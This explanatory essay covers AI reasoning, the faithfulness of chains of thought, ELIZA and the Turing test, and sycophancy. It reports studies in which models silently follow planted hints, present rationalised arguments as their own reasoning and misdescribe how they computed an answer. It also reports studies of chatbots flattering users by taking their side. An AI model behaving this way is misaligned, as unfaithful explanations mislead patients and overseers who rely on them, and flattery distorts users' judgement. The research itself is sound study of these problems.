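The proof starts from the grid. A grid point with coordinates a and b can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers form a system in which one can add, multiply and factorise, and the twelve neighbours at distance 5 come from the different ways of factorising 25 in this system. Mathematicians know many larger systems of this kind, called number fields. In the ones the proof uses, each number has f coordinates, each of which is a point in its own plane. Erdős's grid is the case where f is 1.

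The construction takes all the numbers of a suitable kind within a fixed range and keeps only one coordinate of each. This leaves an ordinary set of points in one plane. If the difference between two of the numbers has length 1 in every coordinate, their points are one unit apart. In the simplified proof, the number of points is at most Bᶠ and the number of pairs, counting each pair in both directions, is at least Aᶠ. Therefore:

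log(pairs) / log(points) ≥ log Aᶠ / log Bᶠ = log A / log B

The f cancels, so letting f grow gives ever larger sets of points with the same exponent. If B were 100 and A were 110 (invented numbers), that exponent would be at least 1.02.

The hard part is keeping A and B constant, with A larger than B. In most sequences of number fields, the numbers spread more thinly as f grows, so there are too few pairs. The model used a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich, which provides an infinite sequence of fields where this spreading stays limited. It also made certain primes split into many factors in those fields, which produces many differences of length 1. In one worked example of the simplified proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is only slightly above 1, but the conjecture allowed no fixed excess.

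This counts as reasoning by the definitions computer scientists use. The model reached its conclusion through intermediate concepts, and the conclusion depends on them, because the argument would fail without control over the spreading. The model could not have recalled the answer, because nobody had found it and the literature mostly suggested the opposite. Boghossian's parrot can recite a valid argument only after someone else has made it. The proof cannot show whether the model also took its premises to support its conclusion, as Boghossian requires of a thinker.

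A sceptic can reply that the ingredients of the construction were all familiar. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, thinks people missed it because finding it took an unlikely combination of circumstances. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, explore other number fields, and know enough about them to see that existing theory could complete the construction. The model could work on the problem at length and draw on the relevant theory.

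The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposes measuring how much originality a proof needed by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the model's result, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to replace the grid with another number system, and to let the systems grow. He guesses that the full series would be fairly short. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to a leading mathematics journal "without any hesitation".

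Mathematicians also do much of their work by recombining known theorems, so the sceptic's reply is a stronger objection to the result's originality than to the reasoning behind it. A publicly available model later found the central idea too. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem after OpenAI's announcement, without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward partial results and failed attempts, and it independently arrived at the same basic construction.

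Since then AI has also produced proofs, which Gowers had found harder to imagine. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant can be calculated quickly, and the proofs establish that there is no comparably fast way to calculate the permanent using additions and multiplications. Both proofs have a version for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s, so a model that only repeated familiar solutions could not have proved it.

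### Easy questions, sixteen times

AI can now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but it still gets simple questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and ask why leading models sometimes can't count the coffee mugs in a picture. Their test has 544 short questions in 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants that need the same skill.

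The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four versions four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

The measure is severe. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, this is:

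C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With one mistake in six answers, the ratio C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) is 5/15, or one third. A model that gets 23 of a group's 24 answers right therefore scores only 33% for that group.

The models' mistakes were also concentrated on particular questions. Because of this, the best models did much better than they would have if their errors had been independent, when a 3% chance of error on each answer would give sixteen right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They answered it wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants. Something about that variant misled nearly all the models, although it required the same skill as the others.

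About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image and had little to do with reasoning. In another 8%, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, which is the mistake the altered riddles were designed to catch. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, though most of the questions contained no such trap. The models used a chain of thought, so doing so does not eliminate the mistake.

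Reasoning before answering does help a great deal with text. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Results from models that answer at once, as in the riddle study, are therefore a poor guide to what the same models can do when they reason first.

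Kelly and colleagues also designed the test to be hard for models, keeping a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it and at least three out of four people had solved the original. Even so, people answered 90.8% of the originals correctly, a lower share than the best models achieved on the whole set. The researchers did not ask people to answer sixteen times. In the larger pool from which they chose the final questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

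Consistency matters more in a clinic than in mathematics. Someone using a model on an open problem needs only one correct proof and can discard a hundred failed ones, because a checker such as Lean will identify the correct one. A patient who asks about a headache reads one reply and usually has no way to check it.

### People and familiar scenes

Many of the participants in Studdiford and Lupyan's study thought that soup on a table would get warmer when someone turned on the stove, and their answers also changed with details that should not have mattered. These results challenge the assumption behind many perturbation tests that people would pass them.

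When the question was about coffee instead of soup, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew. People were also twice as likely to think that knocking over an empty teapot makes a table wet as to think that knocking over an empty jar does. Models' answers showed similar patterns.

A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and some wrote down a justification for the wrong answer, so these errors were not just lapses of attention.

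People who assumed the stew was heated may not have made a pure error of reasoning. People usually mention things for a reason, and somebody who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat it, so filling in the missing step is usually right. Coffee near a stove suggests this less strongly, because fewer people heat coffee that way. A similar defence applies to the models in the riddle study, since most texts that sound like riddles do contain a trick and it is usually sensible to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues consider this defence and reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. The same objection applies to the people, who failed to check where the stew was.

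A system that fails such a test has given too much weight to a problem's resemblance to a familiar one, but this doesn't prove that it cannot reason. People were misled by a familiar kitchen and the models by a familiar riddle, and each group did better on the problem that misled the other. The questions people find difficult are therefore not a reliable guide to where a chatbot will go wrong.

### What is left of the contrast

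Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that pattern matching and reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on how much of the earlier text the model needs to find the next step. A pupil solving 2x + 4 = 10, for example, subtracts 4 and writes 2x = 6. From then on she needs only the new line to continue.

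This lets a model learn a great deal from few examples. Suppose the solutions to a type of problem have 21 stages, with ten possible lines at each. There are 10²¹ complete solutions, far too many to memorise, but only 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 different steps from one line to the next. A model that has learned those steps can combine them into solutions it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues confirmed this with networks trained on artificial problems. In some cases the training data contained only about one in 100 billion of the possible solutions, and the network could still reproduce more than 95% of them.

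Each step in such a solution is a learned pattern, but the solution as a whole meets the definition of reasoning by steps. Pattern matching therefore does not rule out reasoning in a model, just as having practised subtracting from both sides does not rule it out in a pupil doing algebra.

Writing out the steps can also make a model more vulnerable to errors. Nadgir and colleagues trained a small model to solve equations and to write down the current equation after every operation. This made it more accurate, but also more fragile when they inserted random operations into its working, because it tended to carry an error from one line into the next. A model that wrote down fewer intermediate results recovered more often. An early mistake about a patient's symptoms may carry through a long chain of thought in a similar way, although this experiment covered only equations and questions about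 short stories.

A model can retrieve an answer because the whole problem looks familiar or build one from steps that fit the details, and the difference is one of degree. The answer about the cowboy's horse is close to pure retrieval, while the unit distance proof was mostly built from such steps. Models from the same year produced both, so how a model handles one kind of problem is weak evidence of how it will handle another.

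Whether a model reasons or repeats familiar patterns matters most to a patient when an otherwise familiar description contains one unfamiliar detail. A message may read like thousands of others about migraine except that the pain began within seconds, or that the writer is 30 weeks pregnant. A chatbot that gives this patient the usual migraine answer will be wrong, even though that answer is right for most people who send similar messages.

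## Are a model's stated reasons the ones that produced its answer?

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the sudden headache to go to hospital because the pain began within seconds. The advice is right and the reason is good, but the reason may not have produced the advice. Perhaps she also wrote that her sister, a nurse, thought she should go, and the chatbot would have told her to stay at home if her sister had recommended that instead.

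Patients can rarely check every step of a model's argument, and busy clinicians often don't. They use the stated reasons to judge whether the advice fits this case and whether to trust the model in the next one. If the sister's opinion determined the answer, the stated reason will mislead them about both. A doctor who can check every step may not care whether that argument produced the answer.

### What makes an explanation faithful

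A faithful explanation gives reasons that helped produce the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Each stated step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps, and the explanation must include every critical cause. They also want the steps to be sound, though they concede that a model could give a faithful account of bad reasoning. Most of the disagreement is about completeness. If the onset and the sister both influenced the advice, an explanation that mentions only the onset is true but incomplete.

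### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what influenced an answer, so they plant an influence and look for it in the explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a design from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
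3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then:

cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the software that judged the explanations used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since Anthropic's test. Two methods of judging the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. These percentages are therefore poor measures of a model's general honesty, but in every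 version of the test, models failed to mention some hints that had changed their answers.

The rate also depended on the hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before in 35.5%.

Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could answer correctly without help. They measured how often a model followed a simple hint to a wrong option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the open models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

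They also compared successive training stages of one open model, OLMo-3. After training to imitate good answers, the model followed hints most often but was also most likely to acknowledge them. It would often work out the right answer, note that the hint pointed to a different one, and then give the hinted answer. After training on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own reasoning. This result comes from one model, though preference training is a standard step for chatbots.

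Influences in real conversations are usually subtler than an answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 15 open models acknowledged a preference less often when it was only implied, or when it came through a tool instead of from the user. Models can also rationalise without a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), some models answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

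### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions. When they added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. The wrong choices are not very surprising, because a model trained to follow instructions may well go along with "the correct answer is option B". It is more worrying that the explanations often left out the hint, because the reader then gets a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

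In a larger study, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added to medical questions either invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was right. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 21% of cases after the invented evidence and in 49% after the assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority made the model 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option, but one attributed to the patient made it only 4 points more likely. A patient's wrong guess may therefore do less harm than an old misdiagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note.

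Linzmayer and Elhadad also compared the chain of thought with the visible answer. In the two models that expose their full reasoning, the chain of thought left out the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. Across all three models, the visible answers left it out in 10% to 93% of cases. GPT-5.4's visible answers did not mention the bare assertion 87% of the time. Some of those answers had rejected the assertion and had little reason to mention it, but 61% had adopted it. Young found a similar gap using a rough keyword count. About 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did.

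This gap matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show users, including patients, the full chain of thought of their leading models. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a second model that looked for signs of outside influence caught 46% of the corrupted decisions from the best chain of thought, but at most 18% from any visible answer, with false alarms held to 5%. More detailed instructions raised these figures to 78% and 32%, though the researchers developed those instructions on the same data.

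### Adding 36 and 59

In hint experiments, researchers infer what happened inside a model from its answers. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the pre-eclampsia diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how it added 36 and 59, so they could compare the model's explanation with the mechanism itself. Some features represented the approximate numbers being added, one near 36 and one near 60, which gives a sum in the low nineties. Others determined that the sum ended in 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Barez and colleagues cite this as an explanation that leaves out the shortcut the model used.

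The model wrote its explanation after answering, so the case does not show that a chain of thought written before an answer is equally detached from it, but it does show that a model can carry out one procedure and describe another. This is probably because its training text contains many descriptions of carrying the one and none of the model's own features. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this account. It asked models to predict their own behaviour, and the leading models' predictions matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The predictions seemed to reflect how AI assistants generally behave rather than each model's own tendencies.

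### Catching rationalisation from the inside

If a hint settles the answer before the model writes its reasons, the model's internal activity may show this. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested this on three small open models in *Catching rationalization in the act* (March 2026). They took cases where the model gave the hinted answer and its reasoning did not mention the hint. These included cases where the hint had changed the answer and cases where the model would have given the same answer anyway, and the written reasoning can look the same in both.

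The researchers trained probes on the models' activity to tell these cases apart. A probe using activity from before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that was given the entire chain of thought. A probe using activity from after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, and the difference was clear for two of the three models. In a harder test, the researchers used the activity from before any reasoning to predict whether a hint would change the answer at all. The AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

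In one example, they also tried to use Qwen3-8B's activity to identify which option the hint had favoured. At one layer, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance rate of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. This suggests that information about the hint becomes prominent again as the model approaches its answer, although the text never mentions it.

The early probe may have succeeded by detecting that the model was unsure, and so easier to sway, rather than that it had already chosen its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not establish which features their probes relied on, or whether those features cause the rationalisation. They also trained the probes on thousands of examples with known hints, but a hospital would rarely know which influence to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of model behaviour in more varied situations,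 and none of its interpretability tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

### People invent reasons too

People sometimes give sincere but false accounts of why they did something, which psychologists call confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what would plausibly cause it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the usual way to add.

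Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other. His left hand, guided by the half that had seen the snow, pointed to a picture of a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

These findings undermine the argument that models cannot reason because they invent reasons, since people invent them too. But the findings do not make a model's invented reasons acceptable in a clinic. Barez and colleagues point out that others can check a person's account against documents and qualifications, whereas people often use chains of thought without any such check. Training can also teach a model to leave an objective out of its written reasoning, even if nobody intends this. Finally, researchers may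 inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be wrong with a person, so it is fair to expect more of models. This argument is weaker in practice, because current tools explain only part of what a model does.

### When the written steps do the work

The main reply to the hint experiments is that an explanation can leave out a cause without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can never include everything a network does, so a missing hint may only show that the explanation is incomplete. When they sampled 16 explanations for each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. Sampling more explanations hardly raised the chance that these models would mention hints hidden in formatting. A patient would read only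 one explanation, not 16, so even the 90% figure offers little reassurance.

Their causal test is more persuasive. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint, but that did not mention it, and attached it to the question without the hint. They then measured how much this raised the probability p of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = p(question without hint, reasoning written with hint) − p(question without hint, ordinary reasoning)

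With the professor's hint, the effect was above zero for all three small models. The written steps therefore helped to produce the answer, even though they left out the hint that had shaped them. In the headache case, the sister's opinion might lead a model to write more about the danger signs, and those sentences might then lead it to recommend hospital. The danger signs would be a faithful but incomplete reason, and the patient would not learn that her sister's opinion had changed the recommendation.

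Written steps are most informative when a model can't reach the answer without them. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that revealed the wrong option only after a calculation. Most models silently followed these hints only about as often as they would have chosen the wrong option by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints, but almost always said so in writing. The models may have been unable to do the calculation without writing it down, or they may have been less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

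Whether a model needs written steps depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot and colleagues measured the need as accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy without one. For multiplying large numbers, the difference was 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. As models become able to do more without written steps, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. For now, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, not as the model's account of its own thinking. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found that a scratchpad may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model.

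Models don't seem to need written reasoning to answer many medical exam questions. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in such questions and gave them to 14 models, most of them small or old. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. After 72.9% of the edits to severity, negation, age or sex, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

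That figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually right. Good reasoning may also leave out a detail that makes no difference. Two other results from Xu and colleagues are stronger evidence. Corrupting the written reasoning hardly changed the models' accuracy, and asking for an answer with no reasoning hardly changed it either. Since these models could answer without the steps, the steps did not have to match whatever produced the answer.

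Like many exam questions, linking a sudden, severe headache to a possible bleed takes little reasoning, so the chatbot's stated reason is weak evidence of what produced its advice. Calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function takes several dependent steps, and if a model needs to write them down, they are more likely to show how it reached its answer. A doctor who suspects that the sister's opinion decided the advice about the headache can delete it from the message and ask again in several new conversations, since replies vary. If the advice changes, her opinion mattered, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

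## Why do people believe that a chatbot understands them?

A patient's feeling that a chatbot has understood her is weak evidence that it has. In the 1960s, people felt understood by a program that contained almost no information about the world.

### A therapist made of rules

The program was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained, it looked for a keyword in what a person typed, split the sentence around it, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. For "It seems that you hate me", the rule was:

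(0 YOU 0 ME) → (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, so the left side splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The 3 stands for the third piece, "hate", so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works just as well if the third piece is a nonsense word.

The program ranked its keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so the program could reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the person had typed earlier. Under the published rules, it would have replied "Your life" to the woman with the sudden headache, because "headache" was not a keyword and the "my" in "the worst headache of my life" outranked "I".

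Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a client's words back, because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a client mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the client assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought this assumption helped ELIZA's users keep feeling understood. They credited the program with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves.

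People's reactions to ELIZA surprised its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his later accounts of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that a simple program could quickly induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* reports that he was also shocked when therapists suggested using such programs for automated therapy.

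The story about the secretary is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Weizenbaum gave better evidence when he reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers. The tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than the program warrants is now called the ELIZA effect.

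### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its first form, a judge exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be a woman, and tries to tell which is which. In the version researchers now use, the judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% correct identifications came from a prediction about machines around the year 2000 that was separate from the game, though people often treat fooling 30% of judges for five minutes as the pass mark.

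An easier version of the Turing test has only one conversation partner. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that judges identified GPT-4 as human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. A judge in this version can mistakenly call nearly everybody human. With two partners, the judge knows that exactly one is human and can compare them directly.

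Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this harder version with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Judges chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. A later experiment with 205 new participants used 15-minute conversations. The table shows the percentage of games in which judges mistook the machine for the human; chance is 50%.

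| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

All three models with a persona passed the Turing test, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

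A newer model may have overcome this limitation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own persona instructions and then tested it in Finnish. They expected it to fail, because models train on much less Finnish than English. But in 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine instead and three were undecided. The judges were clearly not good at telling the two apart, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to do so.

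These results apply to text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue and found that listeners judged English-speaking people to be human 86.7% of the time, but judged no machine to be human more than 38% of the time.

### What passing shows

Block's look-up machine would pass every Turing test without understanding anything, so passing can't prove understanding. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Turing didn't claim that passing was logically sufficient for thought. Passing could still be good evidence if judges probed what the machine understood, but most didn't. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges most often cited their partner's style of language as the reason for their choice.

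The persona instructions doubled how often judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human, from 36% to 73%, but they almost certainly did not double its understanding. Judges chose whichever partner better fitted their idea of a person, so a machine could beat real people. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought it was too rude to be an AI.

People may also miss real differences between human and machine answers. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,920 people a short story about a social situation, such as a deception or a misunderstanding, and two correct answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-5. A simple statistical model told the answers apart with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors. People did only a little better than chance. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is chance, they scored 0.77 when asked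 to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's, while GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. Many people still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's from people's.

Passing a Turing test is still an achievement, because the judges could ask anything and a program like ELIZA soon fails. Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who call it mere mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes to talk like a member of a community. But Weizenbaum had already proposed a better test of understanding in 1966. Under his test, a listener must be able to draw valid conclusions from what someone says, not just keep the conversation going.

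### Empathy ratings and the AI label

Patients usually know when they are talking to a machine, and many still find its replies caring. Professionals sometimes do too when they don't know who wrote the replies. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) took six readers' letters from the mental health column of a Swedish newspaper, along with the experts' published replies. GPT-4, which could draw on 20 earlier columns, wrote alternative replies, and the researchers removed obvious signs of AI such as bullet points. 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

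GPT-4's replies scored higher than the experts' for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05) and for motivational empathy, the drive to respond helpfully (3.66 against 3.27). They also scored slightly higher for scientific quality and for understanding the writer's perspective, but those differences were not statistically significant. The clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time, about chance.

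The test compared AI replies with those of a few newspaper columnists, one of whom wrote about two thirds of the expert replies. The people who had sent the letters did not rate the replies. Franke Föyen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which users also rated AI replies to mental health questions as more empathetic than experts', and another in which users preferred the experts for their authenticity and depth. None of these ratings measure whether the advice helped anyone.

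The clinicians' guesses about authorship were closely related to their ratings. Replies they believed an expert had written averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, while those they attributed to AI averaged 2.42. But this doesn't show that attributing a reply to AI lowered its rating, since clinicians may have attributed some replies to AI because they found them cold.

To separate the two, researchers have to show people the same text and vary only the stated author. Franke Föyen and colleagues cite studies in which people found advice less credible and less empathetic once they learned it came from AI. They also cite evidence that patients sometimes disclose more to a chatbot when they know it is one, possibly because they are less afraid of being judged.

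A lower empathy rating after disclosure is not necessarily a sign of prejudice. The clinicians' questionnaire defined emotional empathy partly as sharing another person's feelings. If a reader thought someone had shared her grief and then learns that a machine wrote the letter, she has a reason to change her mind, unless she thinks machines can feel grief. Scientific quality is different, because the same advice is equally sound whoever wrote it.

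### Where the impression comes from

People attribute minds to much simpler things than chatbots. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. People may have evolved to detect minds too readily because failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one does little harm. This tendency is part of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that are not human.

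Language is an especially strong cue because, until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation. Freire and colleagues call the result linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They warn that knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not be enough to stop people from responding to it as a mind. Several features of its replies contribute to this impression:

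- Fluency makes a text seem well thought out. The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that "what is dimly said is dimly thought", and *AI and its consequences for the written word* suggests that people now reverse this and infer clear thinking from clear writing. The reversal doesn't follow, although the conclusion may be true in a given case.
- First-person speech implies a speaker. "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" was one of ELIZA's stock replies, and the "I" referred to nobody who was sorry.
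- Mirroring gives people the sense that someone has listened. ELIZA did it by swapping "my" for "your". A current chatbot can paraphrase a patient's whole story and bring up details from earlier conversations that the product has saved.

Cappelen and Dever, who argue that chatbots have beliefs and intentions, think the comparison with ELIZA is misleading. The impression of a mind fades soon after someone starts talking to ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance may only produce a stronger ELIZA effect. Both sides expect the impression to last, so conversation alone can't settle the disagreement. The experiments that altered a model's representation of pre-eclampsia and changed its next question are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's impression.

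### Learned agreement

Chatbots also often agree with people. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". It comes partly from training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer replies that take their side.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these writers that they were not at fault.

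The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One agreed with people about as often as commercial models did, and the other was less ready to take their side. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies as 9% better and were more willing to use it again.

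The researchers measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and some of these people may have been in the right. But in another experiment, all 804 people read conflicts in which the forum had judged the writer to be wrong, and the effects were larger. They did not depend on whether the chatbot sounded human or mechanical, so a colder tone would probably not prevent them.

It can be reasonable to become more confident when an adviser agrees, but only if the adviser would be less likely to agree with a mistake. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that her headaches come from stress. Bayes' rule tells her how to update the odds:

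new odds = old odds × P(agreement if she is right) / P(agreement if she is wrong)

If she assumes that the chatbot agrees 80% of the time when she is right and 30% when she is wrong, three independent agreements multiply the odds by (0.8/0.3)³ ≈ 19 and raise her confidence to 95%. If it actually agrees 80% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and she should still be at 50%. (The percentages are invented.)

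In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studied novices solving problems, found that a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic chatbot did.

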